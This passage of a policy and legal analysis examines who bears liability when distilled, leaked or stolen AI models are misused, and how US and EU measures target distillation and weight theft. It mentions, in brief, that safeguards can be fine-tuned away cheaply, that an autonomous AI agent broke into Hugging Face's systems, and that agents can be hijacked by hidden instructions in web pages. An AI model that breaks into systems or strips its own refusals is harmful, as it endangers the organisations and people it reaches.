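or 16 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model. K3's licence is a separate obstacle. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that a licence is not free and open-source if it requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and Moonshot requires one from large companies that sell access to K3. GLM-5.3 has the permissive MIT licence, so whether Zhipu must document where its training data came from depends mainly on how much computing the model took to train.

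## Deciding who answers for later misuse

A person who commits a crime with a published model is responsible for it. The people who trained the model, those who published it and anyone who removed its safeguards may share responsibility. How much each of them bears depends on what they knew, what they controlled, what harm they could foresee, and whether a later person's deliberate choice breaks the causal link between their act and the harm.

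### From a transcript to a crime

In this invented case, a reseller offers cheap access to a closed model and secretly records its customers' conversations. It sells two million of them to a lab, which trains a model on them and publishes the weights on a hosting platform. A stranger fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing requests and uploads the altered copy. A criminal uses that copy to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. Treatment stops for a day, and the delay injures a patient.

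| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could foresee | Does the crime break the link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | That people try to distil its model | Its accounts and filters | That copies would appear, perhaps without safeguards | Almost certainly |
| Reseller | That it had no right to sell the conversations | The recordings and the choice of buyer | That the buyer would train a model | Very probably |
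| Lab | Its test results, or that it had run no tests | Training, safeguards and publication | That someone would remove the safeguards and attack a network | Perhaps not |
| Platform | Little, until someone complained | Whether the file stayed on its site | Misuse of some of its files | Probably, until it knew about this copy |
| Stranger | That the copy no longer refused | The alteration and the upload | That criminals would want it | Less likely than for the lab |
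| Criminal | The plan | The attack | The harm to patients | Not applicable |

The lab can't plausibly claim that it didn't foresee a stranger misusing the model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China estimate in a joint report that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

The committees also describe a real case that resembles the end of this chain, in which an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used an open-source tool for testing network security, developed in China and running on a DeepSeek model. The toolmaker is an extra party between the model and the crime. To blame distillation as well, an investigator would have to show that the DeepSeek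 model's hacking ability came from the answers of another company's model.

In the invented chain, the reseller collected the transcripts and the lab released the model. The reseller can say that it had no part in the decision to publish, and the lab may say that it believed the transcripts were lawfully collected. A lab that had opened the fraudulent accounts itself would have neither excuse. It would also know which abilities it had set out to collect, so if it had harvested thousands of solutions to hacking exercises, it could hardly claim that its model's skill at hacking was unforeseeable.

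A lab that commissions the transcripts is in much the same position as one that collects them. A lab that buys them without knowing their origin is less to blame for their collection, but it still decides whether to test the model and whether to publish it.

### Negligence and other people's crimes

In most countries, the injured patient could sue for negligence. In the US, the patient would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury and was closely enough connected to it to make the defendant liable.

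Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, someone else's deliberate crime normally ends a careless person's responsibility for the resulting harm. The careless person remains responsible if they should have realised that they were creating an opportunity for such a crime and that someone would probably take it. They also remain responsible if the likelihood of that crime is what made their conduct careless.

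In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in a Washington alley with the key in the ignition. A thief took it and ran someone over within two hours, and a federal appeals court held the truck's owner responsible. Other courts have refused to hold owners responsible in similar cases, so even with an ordinary object the result depends on where the victim sues. A lab would resemble the truck's owner if it released a model that it knew from its own tests could break into hospital networks, but a lab that tested carefully and found little danger would have a good defence if a criminal later used its model.

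The patient must also show that the injury would not have happened anyway. Let *p*₁ be the criminal's chance of success with the published model, and *p*₀ the chance if the defendant had not done what the patient complains of. If the stronger model succeeds wherever the weaker one would have, the probability that the defendant's act made the difference in a successful attack is

$$P = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

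Suppose the published model gives the criminal a 30% chance of success. The lab's model would have given a 25% chance without the bought transcripts, and the best other open model would have given 20%. The probability that the transcripts made the difference is 1 − 25/30, or 17%, and the probability that publication did is 1 − 20/30, or 33%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so even though nobody disputes which model the criminal used, the patient would lose to both the reseller and the lab.

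The answer can be different for a stolen model. If a thief posts a closed model that succeeds 60% of the time, and the best open model succeeds 20% of the time, the probability that a given success depended on the stolen model is 67%. The formula leaves out attackers who would never have tried with a weaker model, so it can understate the release's contribution. These success rates would also be hard to obtain. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* warns that it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a particular ability of a model without deep access to the defendant's systems and records. A victim who blames stolen answers would face the same difficulty.

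The platform has the most legal protection. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social networks had not aided a terrorist attack merely because they knew the group used their services and did too little to remove it. A US statute also shields websites from many claims over what their users post, but it is unclear whether it covers model weights. In the EU, a host is protected if it doesn't know about illegal content and acts quickly once it finds out. A model copy with its safeguards removed may not be illegal in itself, so a complaint doesn't always create a legal duty to delete it, but the complaint does make it harder for the platform to claim later that it didn't know about the copy.

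### NovelAI's image model, 2022

NovelAI, a subscription service owned by the American company Anlatan, launched an image generator in early October 2022. Anlatan chose to keep the model's weights closed, but within days of the launch an intruder broke into NovelAI's code repositories, and the model and the software around it spread through the anonymous forum 4chan and file-sharing networks.

That November, Anlatan (2022) sent GitHub a takedown notice for a repository that linked to the leaked files and contained a copy of Anlatan's server software, and for 23 copies of the repository made by other users. Anlatan told GitHub that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code.

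Nobody could easily tell which later models came from the leak. In a thread on the hosting site Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a user alleged that the popular image model Anything V3 derived from the leak. The user also reproduced a complaint that Anlatan had supposedly sent to Google. Other users dismissed the post as spam. An ordinary user might first hear of a model's disputed origin through a thread like this, but the thread doesn't establish that the allegation was true.

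Anlatan eventually published the model itself. The file history of NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full* dates the release to 20 August 2024, nearly two years after the break-in. An anonymous guide, *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, identifies this first version as the one that leaked. NovelAI called it its oldest anime model and allowed research and personal use, so businesses that had built products on the leak still had no permission. The release also made it easier to settle disputes about whether a model derived from the leaked one, because anyone could now compare its weights with an official copy.

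NovelAI had built the model on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model that also leaked early. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that 4chan users obtained Stable Diffusion in August 2022, before its release date, and made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The database lists Stability AI, which released the model, both as its deployer and as one of the parties harmed. The leaker brought the misuse forward by less than a week, because Stability AI then published the weights itself and made the misuse permanently possible.

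### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Someone put the full model on BitTorrent within days. Meta had sent the weights to people outside the company and relied on them not to share the files, so this was not a break-in.

On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak, which they called regrettable but predictable. They said that Meta should have known the model would spread widely, and that the company appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, whether it had tracked misuse or sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered alternatives such as API access.

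The senators had a strong case that Meta should have foreseen the leak. A company that sends a file to many recipients with no technical way to stop them from copying it should expect a leak. Their evidence of harm was weaker. They reported that LLaMA would write a message to trick a parent into sending money, while ChatGPT refused. But their examples of actual use were automated conversations on Tinder and Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong and troubling answers. Alpaca came from academics, the kind of user Meta had meant to help. The senators also acknowledged that open models help researchers find and fix problems.

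Zuckerberg declined to comment on the Senate letter about the LLaMA leak but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, VentureBeat reported. Policy analyst Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, called the letter a threat to open source and said that officials and sellers of closed software both find open models an easy target.

Meta became more open afterwards. Later in June, VentureBeat described Meta's reported plans to make LLaMA available for commercial use. On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. These releases make it harder to blame the 2023 leaker for what people later did with Meta's models, since most users soon had newer and better versions from Meta. They don't affect the senators'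 complaint that Meta had shared the first model without a proper assessment.

### Mistral's "miqu", 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, people noticed that it used Mistral's prompt format and came close to GPT-4 on a test of emotional intelligence. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised", meaning a copy stored at lower precision.

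Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers, and that the leaked copy was watermarked. A developer that put a different watermark in each customer's copy could tell whose copy had leaked, but Mensch did not say whether Mistral had identified the employee this way.

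Mensch left a comment on the page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask for the files to be removed. In the discussion that followed, *Might consider attribution*, some users asked Mistral to release the original weights now that a version was public, and noted that people had already converted the file back to a more precise format. Another user called the model stolen and said Mistral might have had good reasons not to release an early version. When someone reported the model to Hugging Face in *Ethical issue(s)*, one reply told the platform to contact Mistral before removing anything.

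Later users could reasonably infer from Mistral's tolerance that it was unlikely to pursue them, though its joke did not grant them a licence. Its tolerance also doesn't show whether the model was safe, since Mistral had shared it only with selected customers. The employee took and published the file and would answer for that decision. Mistral's share of the blame depends on how dangerous the model was and how the company controlled the copies it handed out.

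### Recent thefts and the duty to secure weights

The clearest recent theft of weights involved Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others and has more than 10,000 customers. Attackers broke into the company twice in October 2026. Fireworks found the first intrusion on 6 October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the second, the attackers got in through a cloud provider and reached Fireworks' development machines on 24 October.

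Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the early October breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report, says the attackers accessed incomplete model weights, although Fireworks' first notice had said it detected no unauthorised access to customers' models. Neither report mentions anyone publishing the weights.

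Several other recent incidents involved AI secrets but not, as far as is publicly known, weights.

- Someone reportedly got unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. Anthropic had limited the model to 40 companies, but a security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen".
- Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).
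- A jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, in January 2026. The Justice Department says he took more than two thousand pages of confidential AI material.
- xAI accused a former researcher of taking secrets to OpenAI, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

A developer that knows its model is dangerous has a reason to protect the weights for everyone's sake as well as its own. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report a theft to the state if it leads to death or injury. The law doesn't give victims a right to sue, but a victim might use a developer's failure to protect the weights as it said it would as evidence of negligence.

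The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to secure the weights and the machines that hold them. Many of these developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which the security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights. The code also exempts a model that is less capable than one already free to download, since a thief would gain little that the public doesn't have.

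The duty is harder to define for distillation, because the developer sells the answers that the taker collects, and strict identity checks would burden honest users. But a developer that repeatedly warns that distilled copies of its model are dangerous can't claim it could not foresee the danger. It should be judged on what it did after it noticed suspicious traffic. Anthropic, for instance, banned a pool of accounts and told the government, which is a better record than ignoring the traffic because it brought in revenue.

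### Competing views of who should answer

Some people would put the main responsibility on whoever publishes the weights. The publisher could have tested the model first, and it alone chose to take a step that nobody can undo. Anthropic describes criminals who used Claude, through a stolen API key, to attack several organisations over about three weeks. The owner of a closed model can disable such a key once it finds the misuse, but the publisher of an open model has no way to disable copies that people have already downloaded.

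A persuasive objection to automatic liability is that few people would publish anything useful if they had to answer for every crime that strangers commit with their models. The objection is much less persuasive when the developer skipped reasonable tests or ignored bad results, since it could have avoided blame by testing or by delaying the release.

American courts hold deliberate wrongdoers responsible for a wider range of consequences than careless ones, but they still look for a connection between the harm and the risk that made the act wrong. Opening an account under a false name is wrong mainly because it deceives the developer, which has little to do with a later attack on a hospital. A lab that distilled only answers about grammar would have deceived the developer in the same way without adding to the danger. Others hold that a taker should still answer for everything that follows,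 because none of it would have happened without the original wrong.

Taking a model is much more closely connected to later misuse if the taker deliberately copied its hacking skills, or stole weights that their owner kept closed because they were dangerous. In either case, misuse is an obvious risk of the taking.

Only the misuser is morally to blame for the attack itself, having chosen it freely while millions of people use open models lawfully. But whoever released the model may still have been careless, just as a driver who leaves a key in a truck can be careless without sharing the thief's intentions. A model can also supply skill that the criminal lacked. Anthropic describes lone individuals using closed Claude models to run campaigns against several victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Victims may look for another defendant because the criminal is untraceable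 or has no money, but that doesn't show that the other defendant did anything wrong.

The fairest approach is to judge each party by the risk it unreasonably added. In the invented chain, the criminal answers for the attack, and the stranger for knowingly making it easier. The lab should answer if it failed to find or act on a serious danger that its release added. The reseller should answer to the original developer and to the customers whose conversations it sold, but not for the hospital attack unless it knew what the lab was building and why. The original developer should share the blame only if its precautions were inadequate given what it knew. That would more often be the case when weights were stolen than when answers were distilled.

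### What European law adds

Victims in the EU may soon have an alternative to proving negligence. The new Product Liability Directive, whose rules take effect on 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. Under these rules, a victim must show that the product was defective and caused their injury.

The Directive would help the patient in the invented case more than the hospital. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, such as injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of personal data files. The hospital would have to recover its own losses under other laws. The Directive also doesn't let a maker reduce its liability on the grounds that a third party's act contributed to the damage, so the criminal's involvement wouldn't by itself protect the lab.

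The patient would first have to show that the model was defective. The lab could say that it released a safe model and the stranger made it dangerous. The patient could reply that a model is defective if anyone can strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Courts have not settled this question. The lab might also argue that a file of weights on its own is information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product.

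The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a student who uploads a model as a hobby is protected. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service may well be acting commercially, even though the download is free. Moonshot has a weaker claim to the exclusion than Zhipu because the licence for Moonshot's K3 restricts some commercial use, while the licence for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 does not.

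The old rules still govern products that were on the market before the new ones took effect. Moonshot published K3 in July 2026, so a claim over the original download would probably fall under the old rules, which don't clearly cover software. A European company that launches a new product containing K3 in 2027 would come under the new rules. If the model is defective, that company can be liable as the manufacturer, even if the developer of the free component is exempt. An original developer whose weights were stolen has a separate defence, because it never put them on the market.

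The AI Act asks a different question, which is whether someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's regulatory duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider of the model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is

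$$\frac{10^{25}}{3} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

arithmetic operations. Suppose the stranger spends $5,000 on chips that cost $2.50 an hour and each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That buys 2,000 hours, or about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The stranger can make the model far more dangerous without becoming its provider, because the test measures computing and not the effect of the change.

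A separate rule covers high-risk uses. For example, a company that adapts a general model to screen job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk AI system, no matter how little it trains the model.

### Building on a disputed model in good faith

Many companies at the end of these chains have not taken anything themselves and only want a capable model at a low price. The House committees questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives another example. When an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company investigated largely with AI, including Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers.

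A company that uses such a model is responsible for its own product and should be able to show that it made reasonable checks. Using the model does not make the company responsible for how someone else built it.

**A company should find out what the model is.** The committees warn that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The company should ask its suppliers which base model they use, and keep the hash and date of any file it downloads. If the developer that released the model has a provenance record, the company should read it and ask about gaps.

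The company should test the version it will actually use, because government tests of the original model may not apply to a fine-tuned or quantised copy. It should repeat its safety tests after its own fine-tuning, since even harmless training can weaken refusals. It should also test whether hidden instructions in a web page or email can take over an agent built on the model, and limit what the agent can reach.

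A company that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to send its customers' data to the developer, but one that uses a hosting service has to trust the host's security. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, traces incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion to the October break-ins. At Uber, an attacker used the host's valid credentials to read driver's licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. A key that Cursor had given Fireworks opened a store of records from Cursor's coding agents. Passwords and keys left in those records then helped someone tamper with an extension that Cursor distributed. David advises companies to limit what each key can open, send the host as little data as possible and practise cutting it off quickly.

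**Planning for replacement.** A court order, a new restriction or a newly discovered flaw could force a company to change models at short notice, but the committees say replacement can take months. Switching hosts is easier, at least for a popular model. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

The licence needs a separate check because its terms can change between versions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required a company only to display the model's name, and only in a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A hosting business with few users and revenue of $5 million a month would not have had to do even that. But the same business earns $60 million a year, which is above the $20 million yearly limit in K3's licence, so it needs a separate agreement before it can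 use K3 commercially. A customer of such a business should ask whether it has that agreement.

A licence also can't grant rights the licensor doesn't have. If Moonshot or Zhipu used another company's secrets, its licence doesn't bind that company or stop it from suing. The MIT licence, which covers GLM-5.3, expressly disclaims all warranties, including any warranty that the software infringes nobody's rights. It contains no promise that the model is safe, that the developer will fix it or that the next version will be free. A company that needs those promises has to get them in a contract with a host or supplier that can afford to keep them.

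## Choosing a government response

Governments can target the extraction, distillation or theft, the lab's access to chips, the release of the weights, or the people who use the weights. A good measure distinguishes misconduct from open release, spares people who did nothing wrong, and still has some effect once the weights are public. Few current measures meet all three criteria.

Most of the government responses are American. In early December 2026, the US had a new chip rule in force, a ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies, and sanctions over an older theft of Google's secrets. It had not announced a penalty against any lab specifically for distillation.

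### Measures against the taking

In NSTM-4, an April 2026 memorandum, the White House calls lawful distillation vital and condemns covert campaigns to distil American models. It objects to how a lab gets the outputs, not to distillation itself or to publishing weights. But the memorandum only states policy, and to punish anyone, officials need a definition they can apply to a particular lab.

The most developed attempt is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which the Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also do at least one of these things:

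- get around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

The bill excludes training that follows the owner's terms and treats labs that publish their weights the same as labs that keep them closed, so it separates misconduct from openness fairly well.

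The last item on the list is the weak point, because it requires no deception. The bill covers any foreign person who carries out such an attack, so it could apply to a French start-up that opened an account in its own name, paid its bills and trained a small model on the answers. It would not cover American companies, so xAI's admitted distillation of OpenAI's models would fall outside it. The owner of the closed model also writes the terms, and could make more conduct punishable by changing them. Limiting the definition to false identities and evasion of controls would remove these problems and still cover nearly everything that Anthropic alleges.

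Officials may infer the purpose of the querying from its volume and pattern, its focus on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or its timing relative to another model's development. These are largely the signs Anthropic looks for, and a benchmarking project can show several of them. Timing is especially weak evidence, because large labs nearly always have a model in development. The definition sets no standard for how strong the inference must be.

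The bill also has a gap in the cases where evidence is hardest to get. Its definition of an attack is based on querying the model, so a lab that only bought transcripts may not have committed one. An American data vendor that sold the transcripts would not count as a "fraudulent account network provider", because that term covers only foreign entities that knowingly give customers in China or another listed country access they are barred from.

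After enactment, the government would have 180 days to assess who has carried out attacks. By day 210, an interagency committee would have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The vote would cover only attacks made after the assessment is finished. If the assessment takes the full 180 days, only attacks in the following 30 days would count, which would leave out every campaign of 2026. The president could still freeze the assets of the labs behind those earlier campaigns.

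A public list would name the attackers, but officials could not disclose an original developer's confidential information without its permission. That restriction reasonably protects real customers' data. It also means that a lab could be listed because of a competitor's records that it has never seen. The government could reduce that risk by having its own analysts examine the raw logs and by telling the lab enough to respond to the accusation.

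The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to the bill trackers The Lobby (2026) and congressdocket (2026). In June, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to a larger one. His text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), moved the public list from the State Department to Commerce but kept the same definition of an attack. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when a student magazine article, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), urged Congress to pass it. Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, have proposed their own sanctions over distillation, but their proposal is not law either.

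Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes another proposal, an October bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advise developers on defending against distillation. Giving advice doesn't require accusing anyone, so it needs much less proof than imposing a sanction. Following the advice can still burden honest customers whom developers mistake for distillers.

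### Entity List action and sanctions

The US government doesn't need a new law to put a lab on the Entity List. Officials need reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that an organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, but they don't have to show that it broke a law. A majority of the agencies on the committee that manages the list can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a mistaken listing is hard to undo.

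An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration was still holding back the listing in June 2026. In July, the administration accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 and threatened sanctions. In November, Hansen was still calling for Entity List action against labs implicated in distillation.

Zhipu's experience suggests that a listing can do little to stop open-weight releases. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025 when it published GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to the joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China, NIST identified GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking released so far. The listing did not stop Zhipu from publishing the model or Americans from downloading it. It may have slowed Zhipu down or raised its costs, but nobody knows what Zhipu would have built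 otherwise.

The US has already sanctioned Chinese companies for benefiting from the theft of AI secrets, though not for distillation. On 19 October 2026 the State Department penalised five companies connected to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January. The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026) quotes the department as saying Ding's start-up had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets". The department also sanctioned MiraclePlus, an investment programme that had given the start-up seed money in return for a stake, and three organisations linked to MiraclePlus. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a post on a site that tracks sanctions, lists the penalties for one MiraclePlus fund. They freeze its property and prohibit all transactions with it except the import of goods.

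The words "benefitted from" could in principle cover a lab that bought transcripts from a reseller. But the government would first have to show that the transcripts contained stolen trade secrets, and no court has ruled that a closed model's answers can qualify as trade secrets. In the Google case, a jury had already found that Ding stole secrets. (A judge later dismissed the economic espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing.) The law would apply much more clearly to stolen weights than to answers used for distillation.

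Sanctions also have limited power over a free download. H.R. 8283 relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which doesn't let the president prohibit the import of "information or informational materials". In 2020 a federal judge blocked part of an order against TikTok largely for that reason. It is unsettled whether model weights count as such materials. If they do, the president could stop Americans from paying Moonshot but not from downloading Kimi K3. A sanction could still hurt Moonshot's paid service and discourage large companies from signing the separate agreement that K3's licence requires.

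### Restricting access to chips

The strongest US measure in force limits access to computing power. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the older export rules didn't clearly prohibit. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes.

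Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance" across one data centre or a linked group. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is equivalent to

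$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758$$

If each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 758 of them would take about 382 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of a very large training run. No lab wants to wait that long for one model, so the rule makes it much harder to rent enough chips in one place for such a run.

Training on another model's answers takes far less computing. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July. Suppose each contained 1,000 tokens and Moonshot trained K3 on all of them once. With 104 billion active parameters, that would take

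$$6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.3 \times 10^{10}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{22}$$

operations, or about 13 hours on the same 758 chips. Real training would take longer, since a lab repeats runs and adds reinforcement learning. But the rule clearly restricts the building of large models much more than it restricts distillation.

The rule might make distillation more attractive, because a lab short of chips has more to gain from another model's reasoning. It could also encourage open release, since other companies can then run the model for a developer short of chips. Neither effect means the rule is a mistake, but officials shouldn't present it as a remedy for distillation.

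The rule applies to companies because of where they are based, regardless of what they have done. A Chinese firm that has never queried Claude faces the same limit as one that ran thousands of fraudulent accounts. The only defence for this is that the US wants to slow Chinese AI development in general. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's start, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January.

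Reuters has reported that Moonshot expects longer gaps between its releases. A shortage of rented chips would explain this, although larger models also take longer to train and test. The rule could therefore delay future open models, but it cannot affect weights that are already public.

The eventual effect depends heavily on enforcement and on China's own chip production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the computing installed in the US with all the computing available to Chinese firms. With strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, and an end to licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the American lead would double from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it could be between 5 and 17 times, depending on how fast China expands its chip production. If the US instead let Chinese firms rent chips through big American cloud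 companies, the lead would shrink to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.

Supporters of tight export controls, including Anthropic, argue that the US lead in computing will matter most for only a limited time. Opponents, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that controls push China to build its own chips and that the US loses the influence it gets from selling to China. Rhodium thinks a muddled compromise is most likely, partly because Washington fears retaliation.

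Enforcement has recently tightened. On 23 November, Commerce added the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List. In early December, Congress was still considering three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article from Senator Banks's office, reports that all three were expected in the Senate's annual defence bill.

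### Restricting the release

Export controls can work quickly on a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the US. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including American customers. The order was effective because the models were on Anthropic's servers.

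An export control order would be useless against a published model. US export rules generally don't cover software and information that anyone can already obtain, and an official who wanted to cover them would have nobody to send the order to. Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right points in the chain. Officials can still control chips, access to closed models, and weights that a developer in their jurisdiction has not yet published.

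The US no longer has a standing export control even on unpublished weights. A January 2025 rule created an export category for the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 chip rule formally removed the category. The Commerce Department can still send a company an individual order, as it did to Anthropic. But a licence requirement adds little to the laws against theft if a thief copies the weights.

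The US can't order a developer in Beijing not to publish. Moonshot released K3's weights five days after the White House accused it of distillation. Officials could have ordered American hosting sites to refuse the weights, but copies would have remained available from sites in other countries.

An order of that kind would raise the constitutional question of whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

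The argument for treating weights as speech relies on *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a law professor challenged export rules that kept him from posting encryption programs online. A federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument against is that weights are mainly used to run a model, and nobody can read billions of them the way people read source code. Courts might also take a middle position, as an appeals court did in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

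Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, probably has no First Amendment rights, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad don't have them. But an American who reposts the weights does have those rights, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Court protected Americans' right to receive political publications from abroad.

If a court treated weights as speech, officials could look to *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required such a board to decide quickly, go to court if it wanted to block a film, and carry the burden of proof. For AI, that would suggest a short, fixed review before publication, based on tests of what the model can do, with a judge available soon afterwards. A two-week delay like the one Zhipu chose for GLM-5.3 would be much easier to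 defend than a licence that an agency could withhold indefinitely.

A ban on publishing every model built by distillation would be a poor substitute for such a review. It would block harmless models because their developers broke someone's terms, while allowing dangerous models built without distillation. Laws against fraudulent accounts don't have this problem, and they avoid most of the dispute over speech because the Constitution doesn't protect fraud.

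### Restricting or warning users

Measures aimed at users can still work after a model is published, because a government that can't recall the files can still change what its own agencies run. The US Department of Homeland Security signed an order on DeepSeek on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order does not apply to private businesses or individuals. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025.

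The department based the order on data and security, not on distillation. Its main concerns are that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to them, and that the company collects users' personal information. These are good reasons to keep officials off DeepSeek's app, but much weaker reasons to ban a copy that an agency runs on its own computers, because it sends nothing to DeepSeek. The department also mentions that the models themselves may contain malware or other flaws, which would justify banning local copies if tests confirmed it.

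An agency can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue. That period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication, if it is counted from the signature. The notice doesn't explain how to count it. An agency also can't easily comply if it doesn't know which of its suppliers' products contain a DeepSeek model.

The two House committees' joint report of 20 November centres on that difficulty. The committees compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, which the House intelligence committee warned about in 2012. American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

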